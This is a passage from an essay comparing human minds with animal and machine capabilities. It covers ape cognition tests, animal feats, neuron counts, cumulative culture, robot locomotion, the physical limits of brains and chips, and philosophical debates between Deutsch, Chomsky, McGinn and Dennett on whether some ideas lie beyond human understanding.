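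The pointing tests have a further problem. *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?* collects earlier cases in which apes fetched objects or closed doors when someone pointed and spoke, and argues that it would be extraordinary if apes understood what a spoken command referred to but not what a finger did. In 2011 Jamie Russell and her colleagues gave a version of the battery to apes that had grown up with intensive human communication. These apes did better on the social tests than other captive apes.

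Researchers have missed animals' abilities before because their tests were poorly designed. According to an essay in Asterisk, gibbons ignored tools lying on the ground, so people concluded that they couldn't use tools. But gibbons' hands are suited to swinging from branches and are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them. Elephants initially failed to recognise themselves in mirrors because the mirrors were too small.

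So the size of the social gap is uncertain. Gua's poor imitation suggests that some of the gap is real, since she had lived with people and heard their praise every day. The tie on physical tests is also easy to misread, because it compares apes, some of them fully grown, with children who had another fifteen years of development ahead.

### Animals that outdo us

Other animals are better than us at many tasks, so species don't fit on a single ladder with humans at the top. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in thousands of places and finds many of them months later. In 1982 Stephen Vander Wall let nutcrackers bury seeds in an enclosure, then moved the landmarks at one end by 20 centimetres. The birds searched about 20 centimetres away from the seeds at that end, so they must have been remembering places rather than smelling the food.

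Scrub jays remember what they hid, where they hid it, and how long ago. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays bury peanuts and wax worms. Jays prefer the worms when they are fresh, and those that had learned that worms rot searched for worms after four hours but for peanuts after five days.

Bats judge distance by the delay between a call and its echo. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the echo from a moth one metre away takes about six milliseconds to return. If the moth moves one centimetre closer, the echo arrives about 0.06 milliseconds sooner. In 1973 James Simmons found that bats with brains weighing less than a gram could tell apart targets whose distances differed by a centimetre or two.

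The best-known claim that an ape has a better memory than humans is less secure than it first seemed. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute who had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared in random places on a screen, and then white squares covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. There are 120 possible orders, so guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time, even when he saw the numerals for only a fifth of a second. University students did about as well as Ayumu when they had longer to look, but much worse when the display was that brief.

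Ayumu had practised a great deal, however, and the students hadn't. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let two people practise, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. Attributing the students' lower accuracy to their brains would be the same mistake as attributing Steve Faloon's advantage over an ordinary person in remembering digits to his brain rather than his practice. It's still impressive that a chimpanzee can do the task at all.

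Natural selection adapted the nutcracker and the bat to particular kinds of problem, much as it made rats quick to connect a taste with sickness. Humans can learn a wider range of things than nutcrackers can. But to rank all species in a single order, we would have to decide how much finding a seed counts relative to solving an equation, and biology provides no basis for that decision.

### Why humans and chimpanzees differ

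A chimpanzee's brain has much the same structure as ours, yet no group of chimpanzees has developed mathematics or even cooking. Some researchers think our ancestors crossed a threshold to a new kind of mind, while others think our minds differ from those of apes only in degree.

The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has the simplest argument that human and animal minds differ in degree. She dissolves brains into a uniform liquid, counts the cell nuclei in a sample, and works out how many neurons the whole brain had. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are larger too. A primate brain with ten times as many is only about eleven times as heavy. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size, and about 16 billion of them are in the cortex. Chimpanzees have perhaps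 six or seven billion in theirs. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons in total, but fewer than six billion in its cortex. On this view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and our advantage comes from having more neurons in the cortex.

The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. By one count, the long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a human, though researchers disagree about the method. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. This leaves the child with about eight billion working cortical neurons, not many more than a chimpanzee has, but many of these children still learn to speak in sentences. How the neurons are connected and what the brain is predisposed to learn must matter too.

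A gradual increase in the number of neurons could still produce a sudden jump in ability. If a task requires holding four things in mind at once, a mind that can hold only three will fail however long it tries, but one that can hold four may succeed.

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. They think many animals can perceive relations, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans can reason about relations apart from how things look. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although a key doesn't look like a password. If they are right, humans did cross a threshold, and a very useful one, because a mind that can recognise the same structure in unrelated subjects can apply what it learned in one to another.

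A common test of this ability shows an animal a pair of identical shapes, AA, and asks it to choose between BB and CD. The right choice is BB, which shares no shape with AA but is also a pair of identical shapes. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that some baboons learned a version of the task after thousands of trials. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and her colleagues found that two hooded crows could do it without any training on relations, though they had first learned to match items by colour, shape and number.

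Penn and his colleagues had already suggested how an animal might succeed without a concept of sameness. AA and BB have no variety, while CD has some, so the animal could match low variety with low variety. This may be right, but almost any success can be explained away in this way, and the theory would be more convincing if its defenders specified a test that an animal could pass only by reasoning as humans do.

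The remaining explanation is that humans accumulate culture, adding to what earlier generations knew, which apes appear to do very little. In 2012 Lewis Dean and his colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each harder and better rewarded than the last. The children taught and copied one another, and they often reached the third stage. Only one chimpanzee reached it, and no capuchin did.

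Recent studies have also narrowed this gap by showing that some animals can learn from others what they would probably not discover by themselves. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees in Zambia failed for three months to work out how to get peanuts from a machine. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the method. The same year, Alice Bridges and her colleagues showed that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from a trained bee, though none had solved it alone. Neither study showed animals improving on what they had learned over generations.

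A small difference in how much each generation copies from the last could have large effects. In a simple model, each generation retains a fixed share of the previous generation's skills and invents new ones equal to 5 per cent of that earlier total. If it retains 94 per cent, the total shrinks by 1 per cent every generation. If it retains 96 per cent, the total grows by 1 per cent every generation and is about 145 times as large after 500 generations. Two species could therefore be close in individual ability while only one of them had crossed the threshold to cumulative culture.

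The home-reared apes are evidence against the idea that culture alone explains the difference between humans and other apes. Gua, Viki and Nim had access to the products of thousands of generations of human culture but acquired only a small part of them. A human child in the same house would have learned far more. So there must be an important difference between the learners themselves, even if the largest differences between the species appeared only after many generations.

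That difference may consist of several small ones. Compared with apes, young children seem to copy more faithfully, babble more, and group words into larger units more easily. Each could be a difference of degree, and together they could have taken our ancestors past the model's threshold. The model's growth can't continue forever, though. As knowledge accumulates, each new learner has more to master in a lifetime, and the share a generation can retain will eventually fall unless people divide the work or write things down.

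## Physical limits on brains and bodies

Natural selection shaped bodies as well as brains, and bodies are easier to compare with machines. A cheetah runs at about 100 kilometres an hour, but in 1997 a car with two jet engines reached 1,228. Swifts fly level at about 110 kilometres an hour, and in 1976 an American spy plane flew at more than 3,500. No animal has come close to the speeds that physics allows. Minds might also be far below their physical limits, depending on why evolution didn't produce faster animals and whether the same reasons apply to brains.

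### Legs, motors and wings

Animals compare much better with machines that also use legs. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compares the two part by part. At their best, electric motors deliver at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle. (*Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) gives robots an average lead of 340 per cent.) Motors can turn more than 90 per cent of their input energy into movement, compared with about 30 per cent for muscle fibres in most animals. For its weight, carbon fibre is several times as stiff as bone and about ten times as strong. Animals have a clear lead in fuel, since fat holds about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery. Animals were also faster, more agile and better on rough ground, which Burden and colleagues attributed to their parts working together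 better.

Robots have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to WAM's *Humanoid robot shatters human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that in August a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, which is faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds.

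But humans are slow for mammals of their size. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, cite a formula, fitted to 171 species, for a mammal's top speed v in kilometres an hour, given its mass m in kilograms:

v = 25.5 m^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 m^−0.6))

For 36 kilograms, the mass of their own four-legged robot, the formula gives about 60 kilometres an hour. The robot reached 39 outdoors and 48 on a treadmill. (Tao and colleagues call it the first legged robot to exceed 10 metres a second. The humanoid sprinter averaged 11.3, so the claim depends on which ran first.)

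Tao and colleagues' robot shows how parts can work together. Engineers usually make a robot's legs as light as possible because light legs are easier to control, but a cheetah's legs are a large part of its weight. Tao and colleagues calculated that at 10 metres a second, reversing the swing of a thigh takes about 250 newton-metres of torque, 2.5 times what the hip motor can supply. The motion of the robot's other limbs, acting through its trunk, can provide the rest.

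For flight, AI Impacts (2020), a research group, compared how much weight animals and aircraft can carry how far on a given amount of energy:

| | Kilograms carried one metre per joule | Distance flown per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100–600 km |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 m |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 8 mm |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 2 mm |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 112 | 1.5 km |

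The butterfly flies farthest on a kilojoule because it weighs only about half a gram. When weight is included, the 747 beats the butterfly, and the albatross beats both. *Flights of wonder*, which announced the original results, reported that "evolution mostly won". In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone, and declared that engineers had won on the measure that includes weight.

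The Zephyr's score is so high because AI Impacts left energy harvested in flight out of the scores, and the Zephyr runs on sunlight. A joule is the energy needed to push with a force of one newton for one metre, and 112 kilograms weigh about 1,100 newtons. If the drone really moved 112 kilograms one metre on a single joule, its drag would have to be less than a thousandth of its weight, and even the best gliders only get down to about a seventieth. The albatross gets a similar advantage from the wind. The airliners carry all their own energy and still score within a factor of ten of the albatross, at eight or nine times its speed.

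### Why evolution misses some designs

An engineer can spend years building a jet engine before it runs. Evolution can't work this way, because every animal in a lineage has to survive and breed with the body it has. Half a jet engine would add weight without providing thrust, so natural selection would remove it long before the other half appeared.

Evolution also has to work with inherited parts. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. The route was direct in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, and no small change since then has produced a shortcut. Muscle may be a similar case. *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles* (Rospars and Meyer-Vernet, 2016) compared about 265 biological motors, from single molecules to the muscles of large animals, and found that they exert similar forces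 for their cross-section. Large animals are stronger mainly because they have more muscle. Engineers can use magnets or burning fuel to produce force instead, and they can combine parts from unrelated machines, whereas a bat can't inherit feathers from a bird.

Finally, animals have to grow from a single cell, repair themselves, find their own food and reproduce. A 747 does none of this, because it is built in factories and runs on fuel from refineries. A foal must be able to run at every stage of growth, while its weight increases as much as twentyfold. A living wheel would need blood, but vessels running through the axle would twist and tear. Some bacteria do have rotating tails, which are small enough not to need a blood supply.

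*On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological Grasp and Manipulation* (2017) suggests that evolution tends to reach "good-enough" solutions instead of the best ones. Yet light-sensitive cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the least light any detector could respond to. We can't assume that the brain is near its physical limits or far from them, so we have to compare it with hardware one property at a time.

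### Signals in brains and chips

Neurons communicate mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel along fibres called axons. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who proposed that the brain is a universal learning machine, compares their speed with that of electronic signals. The table combines his figures with standard estimates of the brain's size and power:

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
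|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | about 100 m/s | about 100,000,000 m/s |
| Highest signalling rate | about 1,000 a second | about 1,000,000,000 a second |
| Power | about 20 watts | about 300 watts for one graphics processor |
| Size | about 1.3 litres | whatever people can build and cool |

A human brain is about 15 centimetres long, so even the fastest signal, at 100 metres a second, takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross it. A signal at 100 million metres a second would cross a two-centimetre chip in 0.2 billionths of a second, 7.5 million times faster. Real chips are slower because their thin wires resist the current, but even with a tenfold delay, a signal would cross the chip 750,000 times faster than the brain. In 1.5 milliseconds, an electronic signal could travel 150 kilometres, so a machine the size of a small country could send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

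Childbirth and energy needs constrain the size of human brains. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a newborn's brain takes up less than 0.4 litres. The brain more than triples in size after birth, so the pelvis doesn't strictly limit its adult size, but more growth after birth might mean a longer helpless childhood. The brain also uses about a fifth of the energy an adult's body spends at rest, and for most of human history people had to hunt or gather the food that supplied it.

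Larger brains are also harder to wire. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume but have rhythms of similar frequency. Large brains may manage this with a small number of thick, fast axons. In axons with an insulating sheath, signal speed is roughly proportional to thickness. If a brain doubles in length, width and height, a signal has to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, so the axon has to be about twice as thick. Doubling the thickness quadruples the axon's cross-section, and the axon is also twice as long, so it takes up eight times the space. The brain's volume has also grown eightfold, so it has room for no more of these fast axons than before, however many neurons it has gained.

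Wiring limits computers mainly through the energy needed to move data. Only about 20 per cent of a computer's power goes into computing and the rest into moving data, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020). Cannell estimates that a graphics processor simulating a brain-sized network would have to fetch about 10^15 bits from memory three centimetres away at every step. Each step would take 3,000 joules, so running 100 steps a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this energy use because each synapse both stores and applies the strength of a connection.

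### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour looks even slower when one measures the information in it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate its rate at about 10 bits a second. They count only differences that matter to the task. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute:

2 words a second × 5 letters a word × 1 bit a letter = 10 bits a second

A letter of English carries only about one bit of information because the text before it usually makes it easy to guess. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down a great deal when they copy random letters.

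Movement doesn't limit the rate. In a memory sport called Speed Cards, a champion studied a shuffled pack for 12.74 seconds and recalled its order after a five-minute wait. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so he took in about 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Other estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is a rough figure.

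By comparison, the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at about two bits a spike, transmits roughly as much as the whole person's behaviour does. Zheng and Meister think much of the gap between the senses and behaviour arises because the senses work in parallel while thought proceeds one step at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time, though considering a hundred at once would help them win. This limit may also be inherited. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food, and an animal that can be in only one place needs to choose only one direction.

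The estimate also limits how much of the brain's wiring could come from experience. Ten bits a second for a hundred years, without sleep, comes to less than 4 gigabytes. Setting even one bit in every synapse over thirty years would take a rate about ten thousand times higher. If Zheng and Meister are right, nearly all the detail in our wiring must come from something else.

This assumes that we learn little without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister defend the assumption with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. They calculate that even a kitten that fully adapted to seeing lines within a 40-degree range, instead of the full 180 degrees, would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But that calculation covers only one simple fact about what the kittens saw, so we can infer little from it about how much people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle.

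The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument is nearly airtight for conscious tasks but leaves out the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover when they trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Jiang observes that a turn of a Rubik's cube counts as one choice, although it takes many precise finger adjustments. Which details of a movement count also depends on the task. How hard someone presses a key affects a piano performance but not typed text.

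The rate may not be constant, either. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people used more information to correct their errors when the task was harder. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the processes that select information for conscious attention can handle only 3 to 4 bits a second.

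These rates don't measure how well someone thinks. A chess player who takes a minute to choose among 30 legal moves produces log₂30 ÷ 60, or about 0.08, bits a second, whether she is a beginner or a grandmaster. The rates do show how slowly people act compared with machines. In matches of the video game StarCraft, organisers have had to limit AI players to a rate of actions that humans can sustain.

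### How close the brain is to physical limits

Slowness may be the price of using little energy. Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for a computer of its size and power. His argument starts from the Landauer bound, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the bound is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

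The brain appears inefficient by this standard. If each of its 10^14 synapses is active about once every two seconds, a 20-watt brain uses 4 × 10^−13 joules per event, more than 100 million times the bound for one bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has estimated that the brain uses about a million times as much energy as the limit requires.

Cannell thinks such comparisons underestimate the work involved. In his view, storing a bit reliably takes about 50 times the minimum energy, and a synapse does something like multiplying two numbers using varying electrical signals, which takes about 100,000 charged particles for high precision. Sending signals along the brain's wiring also uses energy. He estimates that the wiring and the synapses each need 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts rather than the usual 20, he concludes that it is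 within a factor of about ten of the limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A computer can use plenty of energy to store a bit reliably and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers could in principle use thousands of times less energy than Cannell's analog method. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

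Cannell replied that these savings would require exotic machines, such as reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and may never be practical. He said he had meant conventional computers and agreed that he should say so. This makes his claim easier to defend but much weaker, because it now depends on what engineers can build as well as on the laws of physics.

Even if Cannell is right about conventional computers, an efficient brain is only the best that can run on 10 or 20 watts. He estimates that a machine equivalent to the brain but a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts and give off heat about as intensely as today's graphics processors, which people already know how to cool. It could do a year of human thinking in less than nine hours. It could also be much larger than a brain, since it would draw power from the grid and childbirth would not limit its size.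 But if it only repeated the brain's steps faster, we would have no reason yet to expect it to think in new ways.

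## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

David Deutsch thinks a mind could be better than ours only by being faster or having more memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack anything else, Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". The passage appears in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

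The reply is hasty because Rees suggested only that some things may be inexplicable to us, and other minds might still be able to explain them. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, for example, but that doesn't make it supernatural.

### The step that computation doesn't supply

Deutsch makes a fuller case in his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

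1. A universal computer can imitate any physical object as closely as we like, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, apart from its limited speed and memory.
3. Understanding is a computation.
4. So the human brain could run any program by which another mind understands something, given enough time and memory.
5. People already have a program that creates explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and there is no fixed limit to what it can explain.
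6. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as any other mind has.
7. Therefore no mind can understand anything that people could not, and minds that create explanations differ only in speed and memory.

Universal computation supports the argument as far as the fourth step, but not the claim that people's program for creating explanations has no fixed limit. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch remarks that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer and that such a machine mainly lacks knowledge. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that someone could probably give an ape a human intellect by changing its brain neuron by neuron, even though apes have less memory than we do. If he is right, an ape's brain is good enough to understand physics but has the wrong program. Some other mind might have a program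 that is better than ours, as ours is better than an ape's.

Deutsch argues that abilities sometimes jump to universality. Some ancient number systems, for example, had a highest symbol, so anyone who wanted to write much larger numbers had to invent new symbols. Ten digits, plus the rule that a digit's value depends on its position, are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch thinks our ancestors made a similar jump in their ability to explain. He is more cautious about this than his conclusion suggests, since he grants that there could be levels in between and only "tentatively" assumes that there aren't.

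Numerals can be used to argue either side of this question. A system that can write every whole number still can't write the square root of 2 exactly, so a system that is universal in one domain may leave out a great deal. But people noticed the gap and invented a new symbol for it, which is the kind of thing Deutsch says they can always do.

Deutsch argues in "Creative Blocks" that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This is awkward for him, because if so small a change let our ancestors understand physics, another might make it possible to understand ideas that we can't. Deutsch would say that the first change left no ideas beyond human understanding, but that assumes the point in dispute.

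Learning theory rules out one reading of "no fixed limit", because no computable learner can discover every computable pattern by observation. But this limit applies to other computable minds as much as to ours, and Deutsch could still claim that people can understand any explanation another mind has found.

He also has to explain why universal explainers explained so little for most of their history. He thinks people had the ability for hundreds of thousands of years, but their cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. He may be right, but small groups without writing would have made slow progress even if they had welcomed new ideas. We also have very little direct evidence about how prehistoric parents treated curious children.

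### The rat in the prime-number maze

Noam Chomsky, by contrast, thinks some ideas are beyond human understanding. He distinguishes problems, which we can approach with ideas we more or less understand, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first stated. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) makes mysteries relative to a species. The genes that let us grow arms and legs prevent us from growing wings, and he thinks that whatever lets our minds form some ideas easily must likewise exclude others. He considers this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

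In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a mind epistemically bounded if its structure puts some truths permanently out of its reach. He thought this would apply to a general learner as well as to a collection of modules, because any learner has to choose among the hypotheses it can represent.

A mind can prefer some ideas without excluding the rest, so Chomsky is wrong that limits on human understanding follow "by simple logic". In this respect a mind differs from a limb, which can't be a wing if it grows into an arm. Solomonoff's ideal learner, for example, strongly favours short programs but gives every program some weight, so enough evidence can lead it to favour a long one. Human minds may well exclude some ideas, but we would need evidence to know that.

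Chomsky uses the example of a rat in a maze to argue that some ideas are probably beyond human understanding. The correct turn is right at every junction whose number is prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) and left at the others. A rat might memorise the turns of one such maze, but to show that it had the concept of a prime, it would have to train on the first dozen junctions and then go right at 13, 17 and 19 without further help. Chomsky says that no amount of training would enable a rat to do this. He reasons that a rat's mind evolved and is closed to some ideas, so our minds, which also evolved, are probably closed to some too.

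Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends a version of this argument but claims little for it. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because the sun lights them and some have moons. An analogy of this kind can make a conclusion worth taking seriously, provided the similarities are relevant. (That two books have covers of the same colour is no reason to think both are worth reading.)

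The fact that humans evolved is certainly relevant, but so are the differences between people and rats. Someone who had never heard of division would probably fail in the maze too, but a teacher could fix that in an afternoon. People can ask what the correct junctions have in common, write down their guesses and learn the answer from somebody else. The rat's failure is therefore mainly evidence about animals that can't do these things. The analogy makes it plausible that we are missing something, but it doesn't show how much.

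Chomsky's other example is weaker. He says that what is a mystery for humans may be instinctive for ants and bees, because they navigate in ways we can't. But a bee doesn't understand navigation. Zoologists understand a fair amount about how bees find their way, even though they can't navigate that way themselves.

Chomsky's best evidence comes from the history of physics. Galileo and Descartes thought that understanding something meant describing it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space without anything pushing, and Newton himself called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Later physicists got used to it. Chomsky concludes that science stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. If he is right, we reached one of the limits of human understanding three centuries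 ago and have since forgotten that we did.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), who call Chomsky and Fodor epistemological pessimists, separate two ideas that this story conflates. A mind may be unable to form the correct theory, or it may form the theory and never find it intuitive. Newton's case was plainly the second. Einstein later removed the absurdity. In his theory, the sun curves the space and time around it, and changes in the curvature spread no faster than light, so nothing acts at a distance. Physicists have been able to use this theory, find its weak points and look for a better one, even though curved space-time is, as Chomsky could answer, even further from common sense than Newton's force.

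### McGinn's closed minds and Dennett's library

The philosopher Colin McGinn has tried to identify a particular idea that we can't grasp. He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if it can never form the concepts needed to understand it. In a 1989 paper he argued that some property of the brain explains consciousness and that we are closed to this property. We know about our experiences by introspection, which never reveals neurons, and about the brain through our senses, which never show us an experience in it. He concluded that neither method can lead us to the property that connects them.

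McGinn doesn't think the property is magical, and it might seem quite ordinary to a different sort of mind. His critics called the view mysterianism, but McGinn (2014) recalls in *Mysterianism Revisited* that he himself called it "transcendental naturalism".

Scientists infer the existence of many things that they neither see nor find by introspection, such as electrons, because those things explain what they observe. McGinn replied that we form such concepts by extending ones that come from perception, as when we picture an atom as a very small object, and that no such extension leads from brain tissue to experience. But physicists had to give up that picture of the atom, and they reached quantum theory largely through mathematics. Consciousness may resist this method too, but McGinn's argument doesn't establish that it must.

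In a later piece, McGinn points out that some things are certainly unknowable, such as the exact temperature of a pocket of air on one day two billion years ago. This is a different kind of ignorance, because we understand what a temperature is and lack only the measurement.

Daniel Dennett argues against McGinn that a monkey can't understand a question about electrons, so its failure to find the answer isn't evidence about creatures who can understand the questions that puzzle them. He asks us to imagine the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. If we can understand every English sentence in principle, we should be able to understand the books made of those sentences, including the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in short English sentences in fewer than 500 pages.

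There must indeed be a best one, but it may not be any good. The library also contains a best book on how to construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can do this. Demircioglu has another objection. Even if animals miss some things because they can't ask questions, they may miss others for reasons unrelated to language, and we may share those reasons. For instance, we understand the question of what it is like to be a bat, and many philosophers think we could never know the answer. (Dennett would deny this.)

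The library is still a problem for the pessimists. If a good explanation of consciousness fits into 500 pages of short sentences, anyone who reads English could read it in a week or two. Someone who believes that humans can't understand the explanation therefore has to say either that it can't be put into English at that length, or that a person could understand every sentence and still not understand the whole.

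### Following the steps without seeing the point

A person can follow every step of something without understanding it, and LessWrong members raised this as an objection to Deutsch. One commenter said that with an endless notebook and unlimited time he could calculate a number far too large to mean anything to him. Another said that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic, but would not have known why he was doing it or been able to work the rules out again if he forgot them.

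A modest neural network for classifying images does about a billion multiplications for each picture. Suppose a woman who has never seen a cat does this calculation on paper for a picture of a cat, at one multiplication every ten seconds. If she never sleeps, she will finish in about 317 years and write down "cat", having followed the whole procedure without ever recognising what the picture shows.

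A defender of Deutsch in the same discussion replied that Deutsch was writing about creating explanations, not executing programs. This is a fair reading, but it means universal computation can't be his reason for thinking people can explain everything.

Deutsch's answer is to improve the brain. He told Patel that if another mind had special hardware for love or mathematical insight, that hardware could only be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so engineers could build a device that exchanged the same signals with ours. The commenter who had imagined himself as a child accepted that a gradually extended version of himself might come to understand anything, but denied that this future self could explain it all to him as he is now.

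If that is the best defence of the argument, its conclusion has changed from a claim about what people can understand to one about what they could become. By that standard, apes are universal explainers too, since Deutsch thinks someone could rewire an ape to think like a person.

### If everyone can explain everything

Patel's main objection is that people differ so much. He cites a national survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't reliably do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether all of them could learn quantum computing.

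Deutsch says anyone without brain damage could understand ideas such as quantum computing. He thinks a problem that affects a quarter of the population can't be due to faulty hardware, so it must lie in what people know and want. He mentions a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, and relatives who quickly learned foreign languages when they had to emigrate. He says someone who grows up thinking mostly in terms of pride and fear would have to learn a whole culture before quantum computing made sense.

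Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that adults might treat both twins alike because of some unidentified trait, perhaps something about their appearance. This is possible, since heritability doesn't show how genes have their effects. But Deutsch rejects the idea of limits to understanding because, without an explanation of what causes the limit, one could claim a limit on anything. An unidentified trait that parents respond to without noticing has the same defect, because it could account for almost any result.

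Deutsch allows that hardware matters when someone lacks the speed or memory for a task, and this exception may be larger than he suggests. Suppose one student needs ten hours to master each page of a 500-page textbook and another needs a thousand. At 2,000 hours of study a year, the faster student finishes in two and a half years and the slower one in 250. The slower student could understand the book given enough time, but won't live long enough to finish it. A theory about what people could understand with unlimited time is therefore consistent with any differences we might find between people who live for eighty years. Deutsch regards his view that all interesting problems are soluble as a philosophical theory, and he agrees that no experiment could refute it.

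Patel also asked about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it, so perhaps creativity comes in degrees and people have a limited amount too. Deutsch thinks the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for getting through undergrowth, which happens to work on doors. He may be right about cats, but a single jump to universality is harder to believe in if several small differences separate humans from apes, as the evidence from home-reared chimpanzees suggests.

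### A proof that would take 250,000 years to read

An example makes it easier to judge whether a difference in memory can amount to a difference in kind. Some trios of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that we can colour every whole number up to 7,824 red or blue so that no such trio is all one colour, but that we can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. At 25 characters a second, a person would need roughly 250,000 years to read it.

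Mathematicians understand the theorem, the method and the program that checked the result. They know of no reason why the colouring fails at 7,825, except that the computer eliminated every case.

Length alone doesn't put a proof beyond human understanding. Suppose a reader can hold only four statements in mind at once. If every result in a proof follows from four simpler ones, five levels of results are enough to connect a theorem to 4⁵ = 1,024 basic statements, and she never has to think about more than four of them together. Steve Faloon remembered long lists of digits in a similar way, by arranging them in groups within groups. This works for a proof only if each part has a short summary that she can use in its place.

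Some long proofs may have no such summaries. A mind with an enormous memory could hold one of them all at once and still might not understand it, because the proof might have no pattern to understand. Other ideas may fall between these proofs and the ones that divide neatly, with plenty of structure but no short statement. We already have some ideas of this kind, since people recognise a friend's face at a glance, though nobody can write down a short rule for doing it. A mind with far more memory might recognise at a glance that a theorem is true, and see what it has in common with a thousand others.

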